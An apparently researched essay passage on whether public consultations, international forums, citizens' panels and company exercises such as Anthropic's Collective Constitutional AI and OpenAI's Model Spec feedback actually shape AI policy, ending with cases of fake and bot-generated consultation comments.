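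The final report has a section on the feedback that summarises the criticisms chapter by chapter and lists the changes to each chapter, which is more than NTIA, the White House or the Colombian ministry did. But it does not attribute comments, for privacy reasons, so readers can't tell whether companies or charities wanted a particular change. It attributes the revisions jointly to feedback, further review and rapid developments in AI. It also expresses disagreement with many of the criticisms, mostly without giving reasons.

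Some respondents wanted the group to consider how AI affects jobs. The group recorded this as outside its brief, which it took to be the governance of frontier models. As at Bletchley, the body that commissioned the work had set its scope before the public saw it.

### From the report to SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, exactly a year after vetoing the first. The table compares the feedback on four subjects with the law.

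| Subject | What respondents said | What changed in the final report | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Key terms needed precise definitions | More emphasis on starting with a narrow definition | Covers a short list of critical incidents |
| Whistleblowers | The draft should say more about protecting them | Mentions protection for people who are not employees | Protects employees who work on critical safety risks |
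| Outside evaluation | Evaluators lack standards and access to models | Clarifies that the proposed legal protection is for outside researchers and not for AI companies | Makes large developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but requires no audit |
| Which models to cover | Computing power is a flawed measure; some would keep it and others would not | Stronger criticism of using computing power alone | Uses computing power, adds a revenue test for the strictest duties, and requires an annual review |

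Much of SB 53 comes from its author. Wiener had put whistleblower protections into the bill by the end of February 2025, before the draft report appeared. In July, three weeks after the final report, he added duties to publish safety plans and report incidents, saying they were based on its recommendations. But his earlier bill, SB 1047, had contained versions of all three provisions. The report seems to have helped Wiener mainly by showing which of his old ideas the governor's own advisers supported. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill that followed advice he had commissioned.

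The SB 53 provision that lets members of the public report critical incidents to the state looks more like the experts' work. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that California combine compulsory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. Some respondents had also asked for a more participatory system, but Bommasani and colleagues do not list this among their changes, so the idea was probably already in the March draft.

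The effect of the feedback is easier to see in The California Report on Frontier AI Policy than in the law, SB 53. After respondents asked for a fuller section on whistleblowers, the report added a mention of those who are not employees, but the law does not protect contractors. The report also strengthened its criticism of computing power as the only test, yet SB 53 still defines a frontier model by computing power alone. Respondents may not have been the main reason for the stronger criticism, since Newsom had made a similar objection to SB 1047. The law's yearly review of the definition does match the advice of the report and many respondents that the state should be able to update its thresholds.

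SB 53 reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This goes against the report, which warned that conventional measures of company size could miss small firms with risky models and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a small entity with an influential model. Start-ups and their investors had fought SB 1047 as a threat to small firms, so political pressure is a better explanation for the revenue test than expert advice.

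It is harder to tell whether lobbying or comments to the working group led legislators to drop audits from SB 53. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. Technology companies and their trade associations had lobbied against parts of the bill, and respondents to the working group had also warned that evaluators had too few standards to apply.

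In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. SB 53 does not go that far, but it allows the state to accept compliance with a suitable federal standard in place of its own incident reports. Several respondents had asked the working group for rules that fitted with those of other jurisdictions, and the group added references to harmonisation. OpenAI could raise the issue again with the governor while the legislature considered the bill. Most other respondents had no comparable access, and the working group's feedback form had closed months earlier.

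## Do international AI forums give civil society any influence?

In an international forum, states have to persuade one another to sign, and nobody has the power Governor Newsom had to choose his own advisers and then sign or veto the bill that followed. Many of these forums also promise companies and civil society a role, an idea they took from internet governance.

### A model from the internet

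In 2005 governments met in Tunis for the second part of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, or WSIS. Their agreement, the Tunis Agenda, defined internet governance as the development of shared principles, rules and decision-making procedures by governments, companies and civil society, "in their respective roles". States kept authority over public policy, while civil society had an important role "especially at community level". Governments would make policy "in consultation with all stakeholders", but civil society would not have a vote.

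Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, trace the definition to a 40-member working group set up by Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general. Most members were senior government officials, the United States stayed out, and the main bodies that ran the internet's standards and addresses had no representatives. The definition therefore arguably did not come from a multistakeholder process.

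The argument in Tunis was mainly about American control of the internet. Since 1998 a Californian non-profit called ICANN had managed internet names and numbers, such as domain names, under a contract with the US government. Other governments wanted to reduce the American role, and the United States refused. As a compromise, the summit created the Internet Governance Forum, an open meeting with no power to oversee anyone or make binding decisions. ORF's *Under the UN's shadow* calls the forum's impact "hardly noticeable" because it has no way to turn recommendations into results. UN members have since made the forum permanent, according to the Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*.

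The United States announced in March 2014 that it would give up its role (Digital Watch, *IANA stewardship transition*, 2016), and the contract expired on 1 October 2016. ICANN's chair, Stephen Crocker, credited "the global Internet community, which drafted the final proposal" (ICANN, 2016). Outsiders have rarely had so much control over a text that took effect. But the US government had already decided to hand over its role and had said that a multistakeholder body should take over, so participants were working out how to do it.

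Raymond and DeNardis count 22 possible forms of multistakeholder body. They distinguish four classes of participant: states, intergovernmental organisations, companies and civil society. A multistakeholder body needs at least two of these classes, which allows 11 combinations, and in each combination the participants may have similar or different formal powers.

| Body | Task | Who holds power |
|---|---|---|
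| ICANN | Manages names and numbers | Each group has different powers; in 2015 the board had to adopt governments' formal advice or explain its refusal in writing |
| Internet Engineering Task Force | Writes technical standards | Participants have similar powers and work by "rough consensus" |
| International Telecommunication Union | UN agency for telecommunications | Companies and others can join, but only states vote on treaties |
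| Internet Governance Forum | Hosts discussions | Nobody, because it makes no binding decisions |

Raymond and DeNardis do not count the International Telecommunication Union as multistakeholder, because people who must simply accept others' decisions are not taking part in governance. ICANN had to give governments a written explanation whenever it rejected their formal advice, a right that civil society groups lacked in every AI consultation described so far.

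The model also suits what political scientists call coordination problems better than it suits cooperation problems. In a coordination problem, nearly everyone gains from a common rule and has little reason to break it. Internet addresses are an example, because messages would go astray if two computers used the same one. In a cooperation problem, someone can gain by breaking a rule that others keep. Raymond and DeNardis note that coordination problems have been more common in internet governance. Limits on frontier AI look more like cooperation problems, because a company that skips an expensive safety test may release its AI model first. If such a rule needs everyone's consent, the companies it would restrain can block it.

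Technical standards can create losers too. For example, engineers' choice of encryption standard affects how easily the police can read messages. Raymond and DeNardis warn that companies can use the multistakeholder label to protect their position, and that governments can use it to gain power over matters they did not previously control. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, considers it too crude to classify processes as either multistakeholder or not, because some that are barely open have adopted the label.

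### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its AI convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty on AI. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, reconstructs the negotiations partly from interviews.

The Council of Europe's work on an AI treaty began fairly openly. From 2019 to 2021, civil society groups and companies could speak in a preparatory committee, submit papers and join its working groups, although only member states could make decisions. A consultation in spring 2021 drew 260 responses, and most participants supported a binding treaty.

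Access narrowed once states began to write the text. A new committee started work in 2022, and 68 representatives of civil society, universities and industry could attend its plenary sessions, but only potential signatories could join the drafting group. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* cites a Euractiv report that the United States had asked for this to keep countries' positions private. According to Euractiv, the committee never formally decided this, but the secretariat recorded it in the minutes as a decision.

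Observers asked the committee to reverse the exclusion in January 2023. It refused, while "underlining the need to ensure an inclusive and transparent negotiation process", according to the official record quoted in De Capitani's *The CoE Convention on AI, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*.

Observers could still comment on the drafts that the committee circulated, but they had little time, and they often repeated their comments in plenary to make sure states had noticed them. The drafting group's papers were classified, so observers could not show them to their members. Before the last session, in March 2024, De Capitani expected observers to have less than 24 hours with the revised text. He was not neutral, since he sits on the board of an observer group's European arm.

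ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023) lists the four main demands that the observers sent the committee in July 2023. We can compare them with Hoxtell's account of the final treaty.

| What the observers wanted | What the treaty does |
|---|---|
| A broad treaty with no blanket exemption for defence or national security | Exempts national security, on the understanding that states respect international law |
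| Compulsory, publicly available impact assessments | Requires assessments of the effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
| Clear criteria for prohibiting unacceptable systems | Lets authorities impose bans or moratoria, but leaves the choice to them |
| Redress, independent oversight and enforcement | Requires remedies and national supervisory bodies, with a conference of the parties to review progress |

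In an open letter published in ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, campaigners also asked for the treaty to cover companies and public bodies equally. Instead, each state can choose whether and how to apply the treaty's obligations to private companies, except when those companies act for public authorities.

Hoxtell credits civil society with the article on impact assessments, the phrase about international law in the national security exemption, and language on environmental assessments in the explanatory report. Government officials told him the groups' arguments had affected negotiating positions and wording. Their accounts are better evidence of influence than a match between the groups' demands and the text, but officials who had shut the groups out had a reason to say they had listened.

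The groups also had powerful allies on some of these points. The preparatory committee had already recommended an approach based on risk assessment, and the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security. The environmental language is a small gain because it is in the explanatory report, which is not part of the treaty, although judges may use it to interpret the text. Negotiators had reportedly removed a provision on health and the environment from the treaty.

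The United States was also an observer without a vote, but it got much more of what it wanted. It wanted the treaty to bind only public bodies by default, while the European Commission wanted to include companies unless a state opted out. The American approach largely won because other governments wanted the United States to sign. Large AI companies had similar bargaining power over the EU's code of practice. Civil society groups lack this power because they cannot sign a treaty and so cannot threaten to stay out of it.

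Companies had little need to bargain in Strasbourg because the treaty would place no new direct obligations on them. They realised this early on, and far fewer of their representatives came to the plenaries after the July 2023 draft. A researcher who counted speeches or submissions would therefore underestimate how well the result suited them.

### Why governments closed the door

Governments told Hoxtell that a drafting group of states would work faster and allow franker discussion, and that leaks had been complicating the talks. The point about frankness has some merit, because a diplomat may hesitate to suggest a compromise if campaigners or rivals at home will hear about it the same day. Many states also had to work out positions on a technology that their own parliaments were still debating.

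The argument that closing the drafting group would save time is weaker. The European Commission, not the observers, had caused the earlier delay by deliberately slowing the negotiations until EU member states gave it a mandate in November 2022. Serious talks did not begin until the following spring. Closing the group did not stop the leaks either. Euractiv was still reporting unpublished changes to the text in early 2024.

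In *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Hickok, Rotenberg and Caunes, three members of the excluded groups, pointed out that civil society had taken part in the talks on the Council's updated privacy convention and helped shape it. The Council's cybercrime convention was a precedent for closed talks, but they thought it a poor one for a human rights treaty because its purpose was cooperation between police forces.

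The committee published several drafts, so calling the process a "black box" is too strong. It could have been more open, for example by giving observers a fixed period to comment on each text and replying in writing to their main proposals. States could still have bargained in private.

### The Partnership on AI

Civil society had more seats in the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016 to discuss responsible uses of AI. By 2020, over half of its more than 100 members were non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

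Access Now, a digital rights organisation, left the Partnership on AI that October after about a year. When it joined, it said in *Artificial intelligence we just became a member of the Partnership on AI* that it hoped to help create accountability mechanisms, and warned that ethical principles would not be enough without binding safeguards. Its resignation letter complained of an "increasingly smaller role for civil society" and said Access Now had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes or encouraged them to consult civil society systematically.

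The members also disagreed about the goal. Access Now wanted to ban facial recognition and other biometric technologies that enable mass surveillance, and it concluded that the partnership's publications could never match that position. Members with "radically differing views" could produce guidance together but could not agree on a ban. Even if every member had agreed on a text, the companies would still have decided what to do with their own products.

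This is one group's account. Other non-profits stayed, and Access Now said it had learned from its peers. Its experience still shows that a majority of seats gives non-profits little influence if the body cannot bind the companies they hope to change.

### Paris, Delhi and the UN

Before the Paris AI Action Summit of February 2025, the organisers consulted more than 10,000 members of the public and some 200 experts and organisations. Governments then agreed a declaration that mentioned the future of work, market concentration and the environment. France had already chosen public-interest AI and the future of work as themes for the summit, so the declaration's contents are weak evidence that the consultation changed anything. The declaration placed no binding duties on companies, and the US and the UK still refused to sign it. Hoxtell cites the summit as an example of how large AI powers can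 crowd out other states and civil society.

The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the series held in a developing country. Attending it cost Indian groups less than a trip to Paris or Bletchley. But attending a summit doesn't give anyone the right to see or amend its declaration, and governments again agreed the text among themselves.

The UN offers a more permanent arrangement. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings of the Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals, so neither charities nor companies have seats of their own, and its reports summarise evidence without prescribing policy. Companies and civil society can contribute to the Dialogue, and its co-chairs summarise the discussion, but only governments negotiate any common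 understandings. Like the Internet Governance Forum, the Dialogue may put a subject on the agenda, but the co-chairs' summary does not oblige anyone to act.

### Poorer countries and groups that cannot travel

Poorer countries and civil society groups often want different kinds of access. Raymond and DeNardis found that many developing countries prefer traditional bodies in which every state has one vote. Many of these countries value their sovereignty highly because they won it recently, and they have fewer experts to send to many informal forums. A meeting that admits hundreds of companies and charities may look more open while giving a small state less weight than it would have in the UN General Assembly.

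Few countries from Africa, Asia or Latin America took part in the Council of Europe's talks on its AI treaty, and China and India were absent, so these countries had little say. Any country can now apply to join the treaty. Uruguay signed in September 2025, but others had written the text. Countries that ratify will have equal rights in the conference of the parties, and the first to ratify will set its rules.

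In Tunis, governments urged international organisations to ensure that people from developing countries could take part in decisions about the internet. Twenty years later, they were still asking the Internet Governance Forum to broaden participation from those countries, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*. They also asked the secretary-general to propose sustainable funding for the forum.

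Groups that cannot afford to travel can work through others that can. The Nigeria Network of NGOs and Transparência Brasil, for example, endorsed the observers' July 2023 statement on the AI treaty. Endorsing a statement costs almost nothing, but this approach works only if the groups that attend can share the draft text. The Council of Europe classified the drafting group's papers, which also shut out groups that had never expected to attend.

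## Do citizens' panels on AI change what governments and companies do?

International forums hear mostly from governments, companies and organised groups. A mini-public, whose members are drawn by lottery, brings in people who may belong to none of these. Mini-publics are also called citizens' assemblies, panels or juries.

### From the lottery to the recommendations

Most mini-publics follow roughly the same steps:

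1. A sponsor, usually a public body, sets the question and hires an organiser.
2. The organiser invites thousands of randomly chosen people by letter, phone or text message.
3. A second lottery among those who accept picks a group that matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and region.
4. Members hear from experts and interested groups, and question them.
5. They discuss the evidence in small groups with facilitators and draft recommendations.
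6. They vote on the drafts and hand a report to the sponsor.

The lottery does not produce a fully random panel, because people can decline the invitation. Suppose an organiser sends 10,000 letters and 400 people volunteer. The organiser can choose 100 of them so that the panel's ages and education levels match the census, but the volunteers may still be more interested in politics than the 9,600 people who did not volunteer.

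Even so, the group will look very different from the respondents to an open consultation. Most people who answered the UK's copyright consultation worked in the creative industries, who would get only a handful of seats on a panel of 100. *What do the public think about AI?* (Field Reid, Colom and Modhvadia, 2023) also distinguishes representative surveys, which show what the population thinks now, from deliberation, which shows what people conclude after learning about a subject.

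A panel's conclusions depend partly on the organiser, who chooses the experts and writes the briefing. Mini-publics typically reach high levels of agreement, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026). Members may agree because the evidence persuaded them, because they settled on vague wording, or because they went along with the group. Deliberative polls, a variant developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, help distinguish these reasons by asking members the same questions in private before and after the discussion.

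### Ireland and France

Ireland has the best-known record with citizens' panels. In 2013, a constitutional convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair recommended allowing same-sex marriage, and 62 percent of voters approved it in 2015. The next body, a Citizens' Assembly, dealt with abortion, which was then illegal unless the woman's life was at risk. City AM's *AI governance*, a column that recommends the model for AI, describes how 99 citizens heard expert testimony and proposed a law. In a referendum in May 2018, 66 percent voted to remove the constitutional ban.

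Opinion polls had shown support for some reform before the assembly met, so Ireland would probably have changed its abortion law eventually. But many politicians had expected the assembly to propose allowing abortion only in cases such as rape. Instead, 64 percent of the members voted to allow it for any reason. A parliamentary committee then backed abortion on request up to 12 weeks, which became law. The assembly seems to have influenced how far the reform went more than whether it happened.

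Most of the Irish convention's proposals never reached a referendum. In March 2024, voters heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that followed from a later assembly on gender equality, although the government had weakened the assembly's wording on care.

The French climate convention is harder to judge. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) traces it to the national debate that President Emmanuel Macron held after the "yellow vest" protests. From October 2019, 150 citizens considered socially just ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030. Macron promised to pass their proposals "without filter" to Parliament, to a referendum or directly into regulations.

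The members made 149 proposals. Macron immediately rejected three, including a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. In spring 2021 the environmental news site Reporterre calculated that the government had taken up only about 10 percent of the proposals unchanged. Ministers said they had acted on about 100, or two-thirds, but that count included proposals they had only partly carried out. At their last meeting, the members gave the government 3.3 out of 10 for how it had treated their work.

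Domestic flights show why the counts differ so much. The convention's members wanted to ban flights on routes that a train could cover in under four hours, and the law set the limit at two and a half. Ministers could count this as partial adoption and critics as rejection. Neither count measures the convention's influence, because the government had already imposed the lower limit on Air France as a condition of its rescue, weeks before the convention finished. The French government, like the Spanish councils that Font and colleagues studied, found it easiest to adopt proposals that matched its existing plans.

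### Panels on AI

| Panel | Members | Subject | Organiser or sponsor | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel on AI, UK, 2023 | 11 | What the public wants from AI governance | Connected by Data, a campaign group | No government reply to its recommendations was promised |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 | The EU's approach to AI | The Belgian government, during its EU presidency | A report to policymakers, after the AI Act had been negotiated |
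| Taiwan's online deliberation, 2024 | 447 | AI and trustworthy online information | The digital ministry, with Stanford University | A law on fraudulent advertising four months later |
| German forum on disinformation, 2024 | About 120 | Fake news, including AI-generated content | The Bertelsmann Foundation, with the interior ministry | Recommendations to the interior minister |

The People's Panel spent the week of the Bletchley summit at the AI Fringe, listening to talks and questioning speakers. Its recommendations included a global body to govern AI, a UK system in which citizens are central to decisions, and support for people whose jobs change. The panel had only 11 members, so its votes are weak evidence of national opinion. Two weeks after the summit, Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6* (2023) welcomed a mention of the panel in a charity's account of an event on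 AI and climate change, and asked readers where else people were using its recommendations. The mention was publicity rather than influence on policy, but the panel did give members of the public some presence that week, when they had almost none at the summit itself.

The Belgian panel was larger and had an official sponsor, but it met too late to shape the EU's AI Act. EU negotiators had agreed the Act's content in December 2023, and the panel met over three weekends between February and April 2024. Its members could still comment on how the EU should apply the law or what it should do next.

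The panel most likely to have changed policy was held in Taiwan. In March 2024, when scam advertisements with faked images of celebrities were a serious problem, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers and selected 447 people to deliberate online in small groups. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, has said that participants wanted platforms to verify who was paying for advertisements and to share liability for the losses. In July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with requirements of both kinds.

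However, Taiwan had already tightened its rules on investment advertisements in 2023, and the ministry that organised the deliberation wanted to act against scams. Much of the evidence for the panel's influence also comes from Tang, who had a stake in its success. The deliberation probably made it easier for officials to impose costs on large platforms, because they could show that a cross-section of the public supported this. The case is weaker evidence that the participants gave the government a new idea.

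*From Clicks to Consensus* notes that members of Germany's forum on disinformation also worked with suggestions from thousands of people online. This combines the reach of an open consultation with the balance of a panel chosen by lottery. The forum reported in September 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed that November, which left ministers little time to act.

One-off panels are easy to forget when the government changes. A permanent assembly could follow up on its recommendations a year later. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made mini-publics a permanent part of city government, though not specifically for AI. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* proposes a permanent, properly funded assembly on AI for Scotland. The report cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60 percent of UK adults felt they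 had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

### How Anthropic turned votes into training rules

AI companies could act on public input faster than governments because they can change a product without parliamentary approval. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tested whether the public could help write a model's rules. They used Constitutional AI, which trains a model to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution.

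For the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people with no familiarity with generative AI. (The two opinion groups they report add up to 1,094, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.) Participants voted on statements on Polis and could add their own. This was not a full mini-public, because participants did not hear evidence or talk to one another.

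The organisers began with 21 statements of their own, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and irrelevant statements, which left 275. It treated "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to do so. That was a reasonable engineering judgement, but it meant that participants could not vote on the idea.

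Polis divided the participants into two groups that tended to vote differently. The team then scored each statement by its support in both:

group-aware consensus = share of group A who agree × share of group B who agree

The score makes it harder for the larger group to outvote the smaller one. Group A had 708 members and group B had 386. If 95 percent of A and 40 percent of B agreed with a statement, about 76 percent of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The team set the threshold at about 0.723, so even a statement with 85 percent support in each group would have narrowly missed it. They chose this threshold to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which made the two easier to compare. The threshold also excluded divisive subjects, on which a company might most need to know what the public thinks.

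Finally, the researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For instance, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". The final list had 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023).

About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. The team trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, which makes this an unusually clean test of what public input changed:

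- **Ability.** The models were nearly identical. The public model scored 72.3 percent on a broad knowledge test and the standard model 72.4 percent. On school mathematics they scored 85.6 and 85.2 percent.
- **Social bias.** The public model showed less bias in all nine categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.
- **Human ratings.** Raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. The standard model did slightly better on harmlessness, by a margin that was only just statistically significant.
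- **Political opinions.** The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans in every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion.

The last result shows that following the public's rules is different from sharing the public's opinions. Participants asked for an impartial chatbot and got one whose answers were less like their own. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

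*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) presents the experiment as pointing towards a more democratic way of shaping AI. The experiment had one traceable effect on a product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that it had added a principle from this research that the model should be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic's earlier constitution had no specific focus on accessibility, so the addition is good evidence of influence, though on only one principle out of 75.

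### Anthropic's 2026 constitution

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from "various external experts" and earlier Claude models, and would probably consult experts in law, philosophy, theology, psychology and other fields on future versions. It did not mention a public process. Askell, Carlsmith et al. (2026) also thank colleagues and external reviewers in *Claude's Constitution*.

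In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) objects that the new constitution neither mentions the 2023 experiment nor includes any of its lessons. Abiri argues that the company had shown public input to be feasible and useful, then ignored its own evidence. In Abiri's view, publishing the rules makes the company transparent but does not give it democratic authority.

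The complaint about process is well founded. It is harder to establish that Anthropic kept none of the lessons, since its new document instructs Claude to be even-handed on political subjects, as the 2023 participants wanted. Anthropic could have reached that position for its own reasons, and outsiders can't tell because it hasn't published an account of what it kept from the experiment. Reusing the 2023 method would also have been difficult, because it produced short, separate principles and Anthropic had decided that long explanations worked better, but the company could still have asked a panel to comment on a draft.

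Joe Carlsmith (2026), a lead author of Anthropic's constitution, told an audience at Yale Law School that such documents might in future be subject to "more official democratic processes". He was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help decide how AI systems should behave. OpenAI said in advance that the experiments would not bind it. The grants produced tools and prototypes rather than policies that OpenAI could accept or reject, and in January 2024 the company announced a team to build on them. *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* (Andresen, 2023) describes a separate pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project.

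Later exercises dealt with OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI reported in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) that pilot studies with about 1,000 people had informed some changes. Another exercise that August involved about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States.

According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. They ranked four possible responses to each prompt, without having read the Model Spec, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism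 of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and an AI system turned these disagreements into proposed changes, which then went through internal review. OpenAI said it had adopted some, deferred others and set others aside. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, gives the main outcomes:

| Subject | What participants favoured | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
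| Political content for a general audience | A clearer rule | Adopted: the rule now states that such content is allowed whatever the politician, party or campaign, if it is not manipulative |
| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Allowing more of it | Declined, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for adults | Allowing it | Deferred, pending research and safeguards |

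The change OpenAI adopted clarified an existing rule. It rejected the request that would have changed its policy most, on political targeting. It had a good reason, because participants judged each response separately, and a message that looks harmless on its own can be dangerous if a campaign sends millions of versions of it. But OpenAI had designed the exercise that way. A mini-public could have heard from election officials and privacy experts and weighed the same risk itself.

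OpenAI's decision to allow erotica shows that counting adopted proposals can be misleading. In October 2025, two months after deferring the change, the company said it would allow erotica for adults. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to criticism by saying that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The announcement matched what many participants had wanted, but OpenAI had intended to move this way before it asked them, and it had a commercial reason to do so.

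OpenAI still gave a fuller account than most of the governments that asked for comments on AI. It published its data, named proposals it had rejected and explained why. It also acknowledged that it had not checked with participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that public feedback has led to many changes since 2024, but that staff from across the company approve the final text. It had also warned that participants' proposals were less likely to succeed if they concerned its highest-level rules, including those against catastrophic harm.

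### Meta's community forums

Meta's forums come closer to deliberation. In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. They read briefing material, talked in small online groups, questioned experts and answered the same survey before and after. One subject was how human-like a chatbot should be. A majority in each country thought chatbots should be able to use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it.

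Meta said the forums' results would inform its work, but it had not promised to adopt them. It later added a memory feature to its AI assistant, which fits what participants said, but Meta sells personalised advertising and had plenty of reason to build one anyway. The forums would provide better evidence of influence if Meta had dropped something it wanted after participants opposed it.

In 2025 Meta, Microsoft, Cohere and other companies backed a Stanford forum on AI agents, with participants from the United States and India. Sharing a forum makes it harder for one company to tailor the questions to its own product, but the industry still chooses the subject.

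### Does a promise to respond make a difference?

Critics argue that sponsors choose the question and can then ignore the answer. Field Reid and colleagues warn that treating participation as a tick-box exercise can damage the legitimacy of decisions and people's trust in them. Some governments have tried to prevent this by making commitments before the panel meets.

When the Irish parliament set up the 2016 citizens' assembly, it required the government to reply to every recommendation and, if it accepted one, to say when it expected to hold any referendum. The government could still reject recommendations. The referendum then gave voters the final decision, so the outcome did not depend on the government's goodwill. France made a bigger promise and had more trouble keeping it. Macron's promise of "without filter" left no room for ministers to amend a proposal or for Parliament to reject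 one, so members could treat every ordinary compromise as a betrayal.

The promise to reply seems to work better because a government can keep it even when it disagrees. But it is not enough on its own. The Irish government had also promised to answer the earlier convention's reports, and most of its recommendations were still not carried out.

A government that commits to responding to a citizens' panel may still choose the panel's subject itself. Since 2019, Belgium's small German-speaking community has had a permanent council of citizens, drawn by lottery from former panel members, that chooses the questions for new panels. The regional parliament must discuss the panels' recommendations and explain any it rejects. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* mentions a proposed Belgian body with more power, which could decide whether to put a proposal to a referendum.

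In the AI exercises, the British government did not have to respond to the People's Panel, and OpenAI and Meta kept the final decision for themselves. Their questions were mostly about what a chatbot should say. Nobody asked the participants how much risk of a catastrophic accident a developer may accept, or whether it should release a particular model. A company could test whether it would listen by putting one of those questions to a panel and promising to publish its response to the panel before the release.

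## What happens when AI writes, reads or debates the responses?

A citizens' panel usually includes a few hundred people at most, while an open consultation can receive a hundred thousand responses. AI now helps people write those responses and helps officials sort them. Researchers are also testing AI agents that would debate policy on people's behalf.

### Fake comments before chatbots

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. Four years later the New York attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021).

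About 8.5 million comments came from a $4.2 million campaign for repeal, run through a non-profit whose members included AT&T and Comcast. According to Common Dreams (2021), the campaign hired marketing firms to recruit real supporters with gift cards and prize draws, but nearly all the firms made up the responses. A similar number of fake comments opposed repeal. One college student in California apparently sent 7.7 million comments, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

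The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud (Today's General Counsel's *AG Report*, 2021). Three firms paid $4.4 million in penalties and forfeited profits (Law Street Media's *New York AG Investigation Report Finding 18 Million Fake Comments*). The FCC's chairman already supported repeal, so the fake comments probably did more to make the decision look popular than to cause it.

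A British consultation on smoking and vaping in October 2023 also drew fake responses, which Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore studied (University of Bath, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation*, 2026). The health department classed 90,835 of the 118,756 responses as the work of bots. Nearly all of these answered only three multiple-choice questions and opposed restrictions on disposable vapes (Bot Mutiny, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation*, 2026). Of the remaining responses, 79.6 percent supported the government's plans (Black, *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, 2026). Had officials counted every response, support would have been below 20 percent. They excluded the suspect responses, and the ban on disposable vapes went ahead.

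The suspect responses to the smoking bill consultation contained no written text, so a simple program that ticked boxes could have produced them. News reports such as *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) attributed them to AI.

### AI-written comments in California

The best-documented case involving AI comes from Southern California. In June 2025, the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people, voted 7 to 5 against rules to phase out gas-powered appliances. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. A spokesperson told Canary Media that this was an unusually high number.

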